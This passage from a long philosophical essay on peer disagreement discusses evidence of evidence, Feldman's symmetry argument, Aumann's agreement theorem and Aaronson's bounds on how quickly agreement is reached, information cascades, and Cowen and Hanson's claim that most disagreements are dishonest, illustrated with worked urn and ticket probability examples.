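| | Claims | True |
|---|---|---|
| John is confident and has strong evidence | 360 | 324 |
| John is confident without strong evidence | 40 | 0 |
| John is not confident and lacks strong evidence | 140 | 135 |

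Overall, 85% of the claims are true. Learning that John is confident of a claim makes it more likely that he has strong evidence for it, and 90% of the claims for which he has strong evidence are true. But only 81% of the claims he is confident of are true, so his confidence should make you slightly less sure of the claim. Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, also argues that the repaired principle is false.

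Roche's own repair uses a condition called screening-off. Let C be the fact that John is confident of a claim H, and let S be the fact that his total evidence strongly supports H. The condition is that

P(H | S and C) ≥ P(H | S), and P(H | not-S and C) ≥ P(H | not-S)

Learning that John is confident makes H more likely if his confidence makes it more likely that he has strong evidence, his having strong evidence makes H more likely, and his confidence doesn't make H less likely once you know whether he has strong evidence.

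Suppose your department head emails that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, but John, a colleague you trust, is confident that it is at 3:30 today. John may have learned that the time changed, or he may have spotted a typo. If he has strong evidence, his confidence gives you no further evidence. If he doesn't, his confidence still doesn't count against 3:30. So you should become more confident that the meeting is at 3:30. The condition fails for the John in the table, because when he lacks strong evidence, his confidence lowers the chance that a claim is true from 75% to zero.

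Of these versions, Roche's gives the firmest support for deference. It has no exceptions, and it applies to most competent advisers, since few people's unsupported hunches are always wrong. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, uses the same theorem against John Hardwig, who held that an expert's testimony can show that she has evidence for a claim without itself being evidence for it. Tal and Comesaña's version also works for most advisers, but you would have to check that yours isn't an exception. Even Roche's version shows only that your credence should rise, and you need a likelihood ratio to work out how far.

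Eder (2025), in *Learning from Others' Evidence*, argues that you can't apply the slogan to a peer whose standards of reasoning you reject, and that people's values can affect those standards. For example, researchers studying how children cope with divorce may look only at the average child if they think one way of life is best for everyone, or look for differences between children if they don't. Eder's restriction on the slogan seems right if all you know is that a researcher has evidence by her own standards. If you also know how often her conclusions turn out to be true, you can learn from them even if you reject her standards.

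Biro and Lampert, in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, reject the slogan that evidence of evidence is evidence. They think that disagreement with someone who is nearly your peer may be a reason to re-examine your own evidence, but is not evidence against your belief. That is reasonable advice if you might have misread something. But the detective with the case against Lefty won't learn what is in her colleague's file by rereading her own.

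### Full disclosure

Feldman says that two people have shared their evidence when they have discussed a topic fully and withheld nothing relevant. Philosophers often call this full disclosure. In his example, Early and Late both watch the six o'clock news, which forecasts rain for the next day. Early goes to bed, but Late stays up and sees a revised forecast of no rain. In the morning they reasonably disagree. Once Late mentions the revised forecast, it is hard to see how they could both still reasonably disagree.

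Feldman argues that peers who have shared their evidence can't reasonably disagree. A body of evidence justifies at most one of several competing claims, so if a theist and an atheist have the same evidence, at most one of them is justified. Neither has any special reason to think that she is the justified one, so both should suspend judgement.

According to Biro and Lampert, Feldman later adopted the total evidence view, as Kelly did, so he came to allow that one of the two people may be right to keep her belief. But if their total evidence supports only one conclusion, they still can't both reasonably hold opposite beliefs.

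Feldman's conclusion applies only if people have shared all their evidence, and he notes that they may never be able to. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) objects that complete sharing is unrealistic in religious disputes, because people with different starting points will disagree about what the evidence is and how much it should count. Even people who talk for years and hide nothing may also be unable to put some of their reasons into words.

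### An insight that van Inwagen could not explain

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen describes such a case in *We're Right. They're Wrong*. He believes that we could not have free will if the past and the laws of nature determined everything we do, but David Lewis believed that we could. They discussed the question many times, in person and by letter, and van Inwagen was sure he knew no argument that Lewis did not perfectly understand.

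Van Inwagen could not believe that Lewis was irrational, or less able or less well informed than he was, and he was unwilling to call himself irrational. But if they had the same evidence and it made Lewis's view reasonable, it could hardly have supported van Inwagen's. He was therefore tempted to think he had some evidence that Lewis lacked and that he could not communicate. Perhaps, through some accident in his brain, he could see that one claim followed from another, while Lewis, whose mind was just as reliable in general, could not.

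People seem to have evidence they can't share. Van Inwagen sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and he can't explain how he knows. Mathematicians are often certain of a result before they can prove it. They often find a proof later, so they probably had some evidence all along.

In these examples, other people can check whether the insight was right. If van Inwagen has usually been right about his wife's moods, he is a database expert on them, and a dinner guest should take his word that she is angry even though he can't explain how he can tell. But nobody can check whether his past insights about free will were right, so Lewis had no comparable reason to defer to him.

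In the end, van Inwagen found it hard to believe that he had a special insight his opponents lacked. He disagrees with able philosophers about many questions. Either the same quirk of his brain gives him the insight each time, which begins to look like general superiority, or a different quirk does, and it is a remarkable coincidence that he has them all. If one side has a special insight in each of ten independent disputes, and either side is equally likely to have it, the chance that he has it every time is 1 in 1,024.

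Van Inwagen therefore thinks it more plausible that he and Lewis had the same evidence, and that both or neither were rational. He imagines the ghost of the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford objecting that if the evidence doesn't favour van Inwagen's view, he might as well choose his beliefs by tossing a coin. Van Inwagen admits that he can't answer this objection, but he is unwilling to give up his beliefs.

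### The symmetry argument

Feldman argues that private evidence wouldn't settle such disputes even if each person had some. Suppose Ruth believes in God and Leo doesn't, and each has a strong insight that they can't explain to the other. His argument goes as follows.

1. Ruth and Leo each have evidence that they can't show the other.
2. Each knows that the other has such evidence.
3. Each has as much reason to trust the other's insight as to trust their own.
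4. Evidence that there is evidence for a claim is evidence for the claim.
5. An insight is not better evidence for you just because you are the one who has it.

It follows that each should count both insights. If they are equally strong, they cancel out, as the two detectives' evidence did.

Biro and Lampert object that people with different insights have different evidence and so are not peers. That is true on the strict definition of a peer, but the argument doesn't require Ruth and Leo to be strict peers. The detectives had different evidence too, and that didn't entitle either of them to ignore the other.

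The fourth premise has exceptions, but Roche's version of it is enough for the argument as long as Leo's confidence doesn't count against his view once we know whether he has good evidence. The fifth is hard to deny. Feldman sees no reason for someone to favour an insight "simply because the one insight happens to occur inside of him".

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Under Independence, Ruth can't dismiss Leo's insight just because it led him to deny that God exists, so she needs some other reason to trust it less than her own.

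The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood holds, in Feldman and Warfield's summary, that it is rational to have a "fundamental trust" in your own moral intuitions, and that you can't trust other people's in the same way. You may well have to begin by trusting your own intuitions, since you can't reason without relying on something. But you can later find out that other people's intuitions are just as reliable, in the same way that you can learn that a friend's eyesight is as good as yours.

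### Knowing your own evidence first-hand

A more common reply is that Ruth knows her own evidence directly but has to estimate how good Leo's is. Bogardus (2009) defends a version of this reply in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*. He imagines that a neuroscientist has connected your brain to Jones's so that you both have the same bodily sensations and are equally good at reporting them. If you feel something faint that might be a pain or an itch, and Jones disagrees with you about which it was, you should give her opinion equal weight. But if you feel excruciating pain and she says there isn't any, you should go on believing that you are in pain, because you are directly aware of it and don't need to infer it from a report.

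Bogardus is right about pain, since anyone who feels severe pain is in pain, but his reply doesn't extend easily to insights about God or free will. Someone can feel certain that God exists and be wrong. Ruth knows first-hand what her insight is like, but not whether insights like it tend to be true. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, calls a related difficulty the Parity Problem. In a long dispute with a peer, you may realise that everything would seem the same to you if you were the one mistaken.

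Bogardus also applies the idea to philosophy. He thinks people can directly see, on reflection, that the equal weight view is true, and so needn't give it up when able philosophers reject it. But a philosopher who rejects it could say the same about her own view, and neither side could show the other what it sees.

Still, Ruth can be sure that she isn't lying or exaggerating about her evidence, and she doesn't know this about Leo. Lackey thinks this kind of personal information can matter. The urn example shows how much difference it makes.

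### A source that may be worthless

Ana has drawn a white ball from the usual urn, so her credence that the urn is mostly red is 0.33. Ben says that he privately drew a red ball. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that he is telling the truth, and that otherwise he is saying "red" or "white" at random.

If the urn is mostly red, the chance that he says "red" is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12. If it is mostly white, the chance is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. His report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7/5, or 1.4, whereas seeing a red ball herself would have a ratio of 2. His report raises her odds from 0.5 to 0.7, a credence of 0.41. The table shows how the result depends on how much she trusts him.

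| Chance that Ben's report is genuine | Likelihood ratio of "red" | Ana's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.86 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.33 |

Doubt about Ben's report reduces how far Ana should move her credence, but she should ignore the report completely only if she is sure it is worthless. If Ben has the same doubts about her report, his credence falls from 0.67 to 0.59. They can therefore reasonably still disagree, at 0.41 and 0.59, after telling each other what they drew. First-hand knowledge justifies giving your own evidence more weight than someone else's report of theirs.

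Now suppose that Ana and Ben trust each other's word, but neither knows whether their ball came from this urn or from another one that is half red and half white, and each possibility is equally likely. Ana's doubt now applies to her own ball as much as to Ben's. Her white ball divides the odds by 1.4 and his red ball multiplies them by 1.4, so both should have a credence of 0.5. Having seen her own ball doesn't help Ana, because she can't tell by looking at it which urn it came from.

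The reply to the symmetry argument succeeds only if you have a doubt about the other person's evidence that doesn't apply equally to your own. Doubts about their sincerity meet this condition, but doubts about whether strong philosophical or religious intuitions are a good guide to the truth apply equally to your own intuitions.

### Religious experience

Religious experience is the hardest case because both kinds of doubt apply to it and there is no agreed way to check whether such experiences are accurate. Suppose Ruth's private evidence is an overwhelming experience of what she took to be the presence of God, and Leo has never had one like it.

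Leo may have no opposing insight, in which case the second premise of the symmetry argument fails. Suppose 30% of people would have such an experience if God existed and 10% would if he didn't. Ruth's experience then has a likelihood ratio of 3, but Leo's lack of one has a ratio of 0.78 (0.7 ÷ 0.9). If Leo believes her, he should move further than she does. But these figures are invented, and to choose realistic ones Leo would have to know how often people would have such experiences if there were no God, which he and Ruth are likely to disagree about.

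Even a small doubt can greatly reduce the value of very strong evidence. Suppose that Ruth's experience, taken at face value, gives the right answer 99% of the time whether or not God exists, so its likelihood ratio is 99. If Leo thinks there is a 50% chance that her report is no better than a coin toss, the ratio falls to 2.9 for him. With that much doubt, it could not exceed 3 even if a genuine experience were always right. If his credence that God exists started at 0.1, it should rise to only about 0.25. If Ruth started at 0.5 and had no such doubt, hers would rise to 0.99.

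So Ruth could reasonably be almost certain while Leo reasonably remains doubtful, even after taking her testimony into account. But this depends on Ruth having no reason to doubt the experience herself. People of other faiths also describe overwhelming experiences, some of which seem to support doctrines that contradict hers. If that leads her to think there is a 50% chance that such experiences are no better than a coin toss, her own likelihood ratio is also 2.9, and her credence should be about 0.75 instead of 0.99.

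If Ruth is a Christian and meets a Hindu whose experience was just as vivid, their experiences may cancel out on the points where their religions conflict. The experiences may still support something both religions accept, such as the existence of a divine reality, if such experiences are more likely when one exists. Ruth and the Hindu could convince each other, and perhaps Leo, that they are sincere. But to show that their experiences are accurate, they would need an independent check, like the proof a mathematician finds after a hunch.

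## What happens when people exchange opinions

People who can't show each other their evidence can still tell each other how confident they are and adjust. When Ben had seen all of Ana's draws, she needed to hear his credence only once. Often, though, people need to exchange credences several times, because each person's adjustment gives the other new information. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how such exchanges end if both people reason perfectly, and what it means that real ones usually end differently.

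### Why people with the same prior can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that both people respond correctly to their evidence. They need not have the same evidence or tell each other what it is.

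In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) explain the proof with an example of two witnesses. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of nearby windows and see the same car speeding away. At first, John thinks it is an old tan Ford and Mary thinks it is a newer brown Chevy. They exchange opinions and adjust them until neither changes any more. Suppose it is then common knowledge that John thinks the car is X years old and Mary thinks it is Y years old.

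John's estimate is X in every situation compatible with what is common knowledge between him and Mary. In some of these situations he had an especially clear view, and in others he knows a lot about cars. If he knew only that he was in one of these situations, he would know that he had some good reason to estimate X, though not which reason, so he would still estimate X. By the same argument, Mary would still estimate Y. But they would then have the same information, and people with the same prior and the same information reach the same estimate. So X equals Y.

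The proof works because an average of identical figures is that same figure. Suppose John's credence that the car was a Ford is 0.7 in every one of these situations. Then it was a Ford in 70% of them, weighted by probability. If Mary's credence is 0.4 in every one, it was a Ford in 40% of the same situations, and both can't be true.

John and Mary don't have to be equally good witnesses. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, both should give more weight to what she saw, and they will still agree. If they are unsure whose eyesight is better, they can also pool what they know about that, such as who wears glasses.

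Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, shows this with four equally likely possibilities, which we can think of as numbered tickets. Ana learns whether the number drawn is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, and Ben learns only whether it is 4. If the ticket is 2, Ana's credence that it is 1 or 4 is 1/2, and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence. But Ben can't rule out ticket 3, and if that were the ticket, Ana would think he might have seen a 4 and be certain that the number is 1 or 4. So Ben doesn't know that Ana knows his credence, and they can go on disagreeing.

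Ana and Ben agree after stating their probabilities aloud. Ben says 1/3, which rules out ticket 4. Ana repeats 1/2, which rules out ticket 3, because if the ticket were 3 she would now say 0. Ben then knows that the ticket is 1 or 2, so he moves to 1/2.

### A conversation that never mentions the evidence

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two people who keep exchanging credences will eventually agree if they share a prior and each could have only finitely many different bodies of evidence. They take turns announcing their credences and revise them after each announcement. An announcement may let the listener rule out some possibilities. Since there are only finitely many, the announcements must eventually stop giving either person new information. The credences are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

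In a well-known example, which Liang also uses, one of nine equally likely tickets, numbered 1 to 9, is drawn. Ana learns whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Ben learns whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The claim in question is that the number is 3 or 4. The ticket drawn is 1, so Ana knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| Speaker | Credence in "3 or 4" | What the announcement rules out |
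|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because with those she would have said 0 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 5 and 6, because with those he would now have said 0 |
| Ana | 1/3 | 4, because with 4–6 she would now have known it was 4 and said 1 |
| Ben | 1/3 | Nothing further |

When Ana repeats her credence in her second announcement, Ben learns that his 1/2 didn't change it, so she can't have been told that the ticket was 4–6. He drops to 1/3, the right credence for someone who has both people's evidence. If the ticket had been 4, the first two announcements would have been the same, but Ana would then have said 1.

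Each person in this conversation tries to work out what the other must have seen to say what she said. They don't compromise, and the midpoint between 1/3 and 1/2 plays no part. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong contrasts this process with haggling in a market.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two perfect reasoners can repeat the same conflicting credences for any finite number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite exchange of opinions could have come from two perfect reasoners, unless one of them claimed certainty and the other didn't agree at once. In one of their examples, two people each say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. Each time one of them repeats 1/4, the other can rule out some of the cases in which the speaker would have been certain. In another example, an expert says 3/4 throughout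 while her listener says 1/4 twice and then 3/4.

An observer who has only a transcript can't show that either speaker was irrational, but a habit that recurs across many conversations is easier to fault. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that if two rational people share a prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and his friend tells him she thinks it is 90%. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, points out that she should expect his next figure to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to move only to 15% out of politeness.

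Cowen and Hanson observe that in real conversations, if John says a car is six years old and Mary replies that it is three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will be more than three. If so, John is making too little use of her opinion.

### Agreeing without combining the evidence

Even perfect reasoners can agree on a credence that doesn't reflect most of what they know. Suppose Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and consider the claim that the two coins match. Whatever Ana sees, her credence is 1/2, and so is Ben's. They announce these figures, learn nothing, and stay at 1/2. If they showed each other the coins, they would know whether the claim was true. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this outcome a false consensus.

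Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that randomly chosen prior probabilities would almost never produce such cases. The LessWrong review illustrates why with dice. If two people each roll a fair die, both give a credence of 1/6 to having rolled the same number, whatever they rolled. But suppose the dice are slightly uneven, so that the six faces have different probabilities, ranging from 16.4% to 17.0%. Someone who rolls the most likely face will now say 17.0%, and her partner can infer exactly what she rolled.

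This is only partly reassuring because it depends on people giving precise figures. Someone who says "about one in six" does not reveal their evidence, and few people know their credences to a tenth of a per cent.

Kong and Schoenebeck give a condition that doesn't depend on such precision. Agreement combines everyone's evidence if the evidence is independent given whether the claim is true. The same condition justified multiplying likelihood ratios. Ana's and Ben's draws from the urn meet it. The two coin tosses are independent at first, but they fail the condition because once you know whether they match, you can infer one from the other.

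Kong and Schoenebeck measure the worth of a person's evidence by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the claim, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If people's evidence is independent given the claim, all of it together is worth at most the sum of what each person's evidence is worth alone. They count people as agreeing when nobody's private evidence is worth much, given what everyone has said. So if ten people each have private evidence worth at most 0.01 bits at that point, their unused evidence is worth at most 0.1 bits in total. This limit doesn't hold in the coin example, where each person's evidence is worth nothing alone but the two tosses together are worth a full bit.

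People who exchange only their opinions can also miss the credence their combined evidence supports when they don't know whether that evidence overlaps. When Ana and Ben had each seen a red ball, and it was equally likely that they had seen the same ball or different ones, they both moved to 0.71 after sharing only their credences. If they had told each other what they had seen, they would have ended at 0.67 if it was the same ball and 0.80 if it was not.

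People may also have a motive to withhold evidence. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if some event happens, and the price acts as a shared credence. Kong and Schoenebeck analyse a version in which participants take turns changing the market's credence and earn more if they move it closer to the truth. Under their payment rule, a participant's expected earnings equal the value of her evidence, in bits, at the time she reveals it. A draw from the urn is worth 0.082 bits if Ana reveals it before Ben reveals his and 0.073 bits if she waits, so she does better to reveal it first. With the coins, she would earn nothing by going first and one bit by waiting until Ben had revealed his toss.

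### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson suspected that honest people might fail to agree simply because it would take them too long. He found the opposite. Suppose two people with a common prior want their credences to be within ε of each other, and will accept a probability δ that they aren't. If they take turns announcing their credences, they need at most

1/(δ × ε²)

messages. The number doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

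| Acceptable gap (ε) | Acceptable chance of a larger gap (δ) | Messages needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

The proof tracks the average square of the speaker's credence. Suppose Ana says 0.5, and Ben, who knows some things she doesn't, is equally likely to reply 0.4 or 0.6. The square of Ana's credence is 0.25, while the square of Ben's is 0.16 or 0.36, which average 0.26. The increase of 0.01 is the square of the gap between their credences. In general, each reply raises the average square by the average squared gap between the reply and the previous announcement. As long as the gap has at least a δ probability of exceeding ε, each message adds more than δ × ε². Credences can't exceed 1, so neither can the average square, and increases of this size can't continue for more than 1/(δ × ε²) messages.

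It is enough for each person to say, without giving an exact figure, whether her credence is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary onlooker who has heard the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own. As the gap shrinks, the number of messages still grows in the same way, although the limit Aaronson proves is about 3,000 times higher. He says he did not try to lower it.

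Some conversations come close to the original limit. Aaronson constructs one in which each announcement settles one disagreement and starts another, because every fact Ana reveals matters only in combination with a fact Ben hasn't yet revealed.

The probability δ is calculated from the shared prior, so it measures how likely the two people should think they are to agree. If that prior is badly wrong, they may end up in a case they thought very unlikely. *Agreeing to disagree politically* notes that the guarantee also fails if new evidence arrives from outside during the conversation, but that Hanson's result about unpredictable disagreement still holds.

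Short messages can also require a great deal of computation. Aaronson has shown that two people need not say much to agree, but not that they could work out what to say. His procedure lets people with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ × ε⁶). That expression is already 262,144 for the loosest standard in the table, so nobody could carry out the procedure. He accepts that it isn't practical, though he expects that others can improve on it.

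### Copying what others choose

People often see what others do without hearing how confident they are. A diner sees which restaurant is full, and an investor sees which shares other people buy. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey of mathematical models, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) note that models can have completely different outcomes even if they differ only in how much an action reveals.

Suppose a hundred people take turns guessing whether an urn holds mostly red or mostly white balls. Each person privately draws one ball, puts it back, and announces her guess. She has heard all the earlier guesses but hasn't seen anyone else's ball. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she goes by her own draw.

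The first person names the colour she drew. The second person does the same, because if his ball differs from her choice, the evidence is balanced and he goes by his own draw. So everyone can tell what the first two people drew. Suppose both said red. If the third person draws a white ball, she has evidence of two reds and one white, so the probability that the urn is mostly red is 0.67, and she says red. If she draws a red ball, the probability is 0.89, and she also says red. Since she says red either way, nobody learns which colour she drew, and the fourth person and everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

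Economists call this an information cascade. All hundred people say red, but their choices reflect only two draws, which support a credence of 0.80. Someone who took them for a hundred independent opinions would put the odds at 2 to the power of 100 to 1. But if a latecomer showed everyone two white balls she had drawn, the odds would go back to even.

Cascades are often wrong. If two-thirds of the balls in the urn are red, the first two people both draw red with probability 4/9 and both draw white with probability 1/9. Otherwise their draws cancel out and the third person starts afresh, so one cascade in five settles on the wrong colour. If a hundred people instead showed each other their balls, the majority colour drawn would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

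Each person in the cascade chooses sensibly, given what she knows. Their evidence gets lost because a choice between two colours can't show how close the decision was. If the third person had announced a credence of 0.67, everyone would have known that she had drawn a white ball. She could also have told them by saying, "I drew white, but I'm going with red."

Kong and Schoenebeck, who cite two 1992 papers on this kind of herding, describe it as a false consensus about what to do. It doesn't conflict with their theorem, even though the draws are independent given the contents of the urn, because the hundred people make the same choice without having the same credence. Those who drew white have a credence of 0.67 and those who drew red have a credence of 0.89, so their private evidence is still informative.

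Hearing exact credences doesn't help people who just average them. Mossel and Tamuz describe a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot in which everybody repeatedly replaces their opinion with an average of their own and their contacts' opinions. People in a connected group always end up agreeing, but those with more contacts have more influence on the result. Suppose Ana talks to four people who talk only to her, and everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and each opinion they hear. Ana's first opinion counts two and a half times as much as anyone else's. If she has drawn a white ball and the others have each drawn a red one, the group settles on a credence of 0.54, but the five balls support 0.89.

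### Whether lasting disagreement is about information

Hanson argues that Aumann's theorem applies in an altered form to real people, who reason imperfectly. A Bayesian always changes her credences exactly as the rules of probability require, as everyone in the ticket examples does. *A Model Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses the term "Bayesian wannabes" for people who try to do this, know that they make mistakes, and try to allow for them.

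Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers two people who would share a prior if they could reason perfectly. If they agree that their estimates meet some easily checked consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a question only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

The argument about John and Mary gives an idea of why. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's credence in some claim is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.6. If both reasoned perfectly, each person's credence, averaged over all the situations compatible with this common knowledge, would equal the proportion of those situations in which the claim is true, so their averages would be the same. Their actual credences differ by 0.2, so their average errors must differ by 0.2. If the true proportion is 0.7, Ana's credence is on average 0.1 too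 high and Ben's is 0.1 too low. If each thinks the whole difference is due to the other's error, they disagree about how large these errors are.

An average error does not depend on what the urn contains or which balls people drew, so Ana learns nothing about it from her private draws. Hanson infers that lasting disagreement is not fundamentally about differences in information. If he is right, people with different evidence who have talked until their opinions stop changing are in much the same position as two diners who get different totals from one bill, and each has to ask who is more likely to have made a mistake.

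This applies only to disagreement that survives a full exchange of opinions. Before they talk, Dr Cole and Dr Shah may disagree only because one of them has seen a scan. People may also have private information about their own reasoning, such as how badly they slept. But Cowen and Hanson reply that people can exchange opinions about that too, and that a lasting disagreement about it would be no easier to justify.

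### Whether typical disagreements are dishonest

Cowen and Hanson conclude that most real disagreements are dishonest. By this they mean that the disagreements arise mainly because people break standards of rationality that they profess and expect others to meet, not that people lie.

Cowen and Hanson doubt that people go on disagreeing because they don't believe what they say, since most feel sure that they do. They also doubt that the reason is ignorance of Aumann's theorem, since academics who know it well go on disagreeing, even with each other. They think the most likely explanation is that people start out believing, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders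 in their field. Yet people readily criticise others for having too high an opinion of themselves. Cowen and Hanson think self-deception keeps people from noticing this inconsistency.

Cowen and Hanson also estimate how many people could be free of the fault. They suppose that one person in ten thousand is, that two billion people each have a hundred long conversations with random others, and that two people free of the fault would recognise each other and stop disagreeing, at least on questions where either might be tempted to favour himself. About a thousand pairs should then have stopped disagreeing. They say they know of none, apart from some relationships like those between fans and their idols. This is weak evidence, since such a pair would have no reason to announce itself, and they admit that it is hard to check.

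They also pass quickly over a simpler explanation, which is that people may not know what to infer from someone else's opinion. To follow the conversation about nine tickets, Ana and Ben each have to know everything the other might have been told and what the other would have said in each case. People arguing about politics can't know nearly that much about each other. The LessWrong review gives the example of hearing that someone's credence is now 70% and having no idea what to infer from it. People in that position who stick to their own view may be reasoning badly, but not necessarily because they think too highly of themselves.

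### Objections to applying the theorem

One objection is that opinions are rarely common knowledge. Hanson himself raises it in a blog post, *We Can't Foresee to Disagree*, where he asks how often a conversation reaches a point where everyone is sure that nobody has changed their mind since last speaking. He answers with the result about predicting the other person's next estimate, which applies even if the conversation hasn't ended. If Mary can always tell that John's next estimate will be higher than hers, they can't excuse their disagreement by saying they haven't finished talking.

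Having the same prior isn't enough to ensure that people who exchange opinions end up agreeing. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists assumptions that Aumann used in his proof but left out of his statement of the theorem. Two of them are common knowledge that the people share a prior and common knowledge that each updates on it correctly. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 0.5, but Ben thinks Ana may have started at 0.8. When she says 0.8, he can't tell whether she has drawn two more reds than whites or has seen nothing that favours either colour. If he has no draws of his own, his credence should be somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, while hers stays at 0.8.

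People with different priors can also disagree openly for ever, as Cowen and Hanson accept. Dr Cole and Dr Shah still disagreed after combining their evidence, with credences of 0.94 and 0.80. Whether different priors can be rational is a separate question. In the standard theory, such a disagreement never comes as a surprise, because each person knows exactly what the other would conclude from the same evidence. Shah could have stated Cole's final credence in advance. People who are baffled that anyone could hold the opposite view are therefore not disagreeing in this way.

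The last objection is that people may doubt each other's honesty. Cowen and Hanson reply that a small doubt justifies only a small difference, just as a 10% chance that Ben had lost count moved Ana only from 0.20 to 0.25.

The more two people doubt each other's reports, the further apart their opinions can reasonably remain. Ana and Ben could reasonably remain at 0.41 and 0.59 when each thought there was a 50% chance that the other's report was worthless. If Cowen and Hanson are right that few people put truth first when forming their opinions, doubts of this size may often be reasonable. But the same evidence should also make you doubt yourself, and they think hardly anyone has good grounds for believing they are an exception.

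They suggest that you might disagree only with people who show more signs of self-deception than you do, such as being unable to give arguments for their view or unwilling to consider arguments against it. They admit that people who deceive themselves would tend to pick whichever signs counted against their opponents.

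## How to tell a difference in evidence from a difference in reasoning

When two people estimate what is in an urn from random draws, the draws are evidence and the arithmetic is reasoning. Other advantages one person has over another are harder to classify as evidence or reasoning, and the classification can affect what each person should do.

### Four cases that are hard to classify

A radiologist and Dr Cole look at the same scan. She sees a clot and he sees nothing unusual. She learned to notice a certain kind of shadow by looking at thousands of other scans, most of which she has forgotten.

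If those old scans count as evidence, she is a database expert, and Cole may have judged his own evidence correctly. If her training counts as a way of reasoning, she and Cole have the same evidence, she is an analyst expert, and Cole has misread the scan. He should accept her opinion either way.

The classification matters more when two radiologists disagree about what a shadow means. Suppose one has seen it in 100 patients, 80 of whom had a clot, and the other has seen it in 10 patients, 4 of whom had one. If they began with no idea how often it indicates a clot, their credences are 0.79 and 0.42. If their experience counts as evidence, they should pool their patients, which gives 84 clots in 110 patients and a credence of 0.76. If it counts only as skill, they should compare how often each has been right. That would probably favour the first radiologist too, but it wouldn't give them a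 credence. Since neither is likely to remember how many patients she has seen, comparing track records may be all they can do.

Philosophers classify training in different ways. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, describe a view on which a person's evidence includes all her background information and experience, so two paleontologists who read the same journals may still have different evidence. Houghton (2025), in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, classifies training in a field as method, a third category separate from evidence and general rationality.

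Suppose Mira has checked a long proof and Paul, an equally good mathematician, hasn't read it. On the standard theory of credence, they have the same evidence, because the theorem follows from axioms they both accept and a perfect reasoner would already be certain of it. Cowen and Hanson point out that private information is irrelevant to anything that is the same in every possible state of the world, as the truth of a theorem is. But they also mention that the theory can be relaxed to allow "impossible possible states", such as one in which the theorem is false. Checking the proof then counts as evidence, because it rules out some of those states.

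If the proof is evidence, Mira can ignore Paul's doubts until he has read it. If checking it is only reasoning, a definition of peers that mentions only evidence and ability would make Mira and Paul peers. She would then apparently have to move towards his opinion even though he hasn't read the proof, which can't be right. Kelly's definition avoids the problem because it also requires peers to be equally familiar with the arguments.

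Suppose half the proofs in Mira and Paul's field are sound, and each of them judges a proof correctly 95% of the time. Once Mira has passed a proof, both should be 0.95 confident that it is sound. If Paul then checks it independently and passes it too, both should go up to 0.997. If he thinks it fails, both should drop to 0.5.

In a third case, one person has thought about the question for longer. Suppose two equally good accountants estimate a company's profit from the same books, one in ten minutes and the other over a whole day. Cowen and Hanson observe that people's opinions depend partly on their "mental context", such as their recent thoughts and chosen assumptions. They suggest that someone who doesn't know which context is most reliable should average over many. If the slower accountant made nine estimates that averaged £90,000 and the faster one made one estimate of £100,000, the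 average of all ten is £91,000. This treats the slower accountant's extra thinking like extra draws from the urn.

But if all nine of her attempts relied on the same assumption, they may be little better evidence than one, and the answer should be closer to £95,000. If her thinking counts as reasoning, he should instead ask how much more accurate a day's work usually is. In either case, she may be able to tell him what she noticed, and he can assess it himself.

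Philosophical intuitions are the hardest case to classify. Suppose one philosopher finds it obvious that free will is incompatible with determinism, and another finds it obvious that the two are compatible. If intuitions are evidence, Feldman's symmetry argument applies, and each should count the other's intuition as well as her own. If having an intuition is a way of judging shared evidence, at least one of them has judged it badly. The intuitions might instead reflect different starting points, in which case neither philosopher need have made a mistake.

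### When people start from different priors

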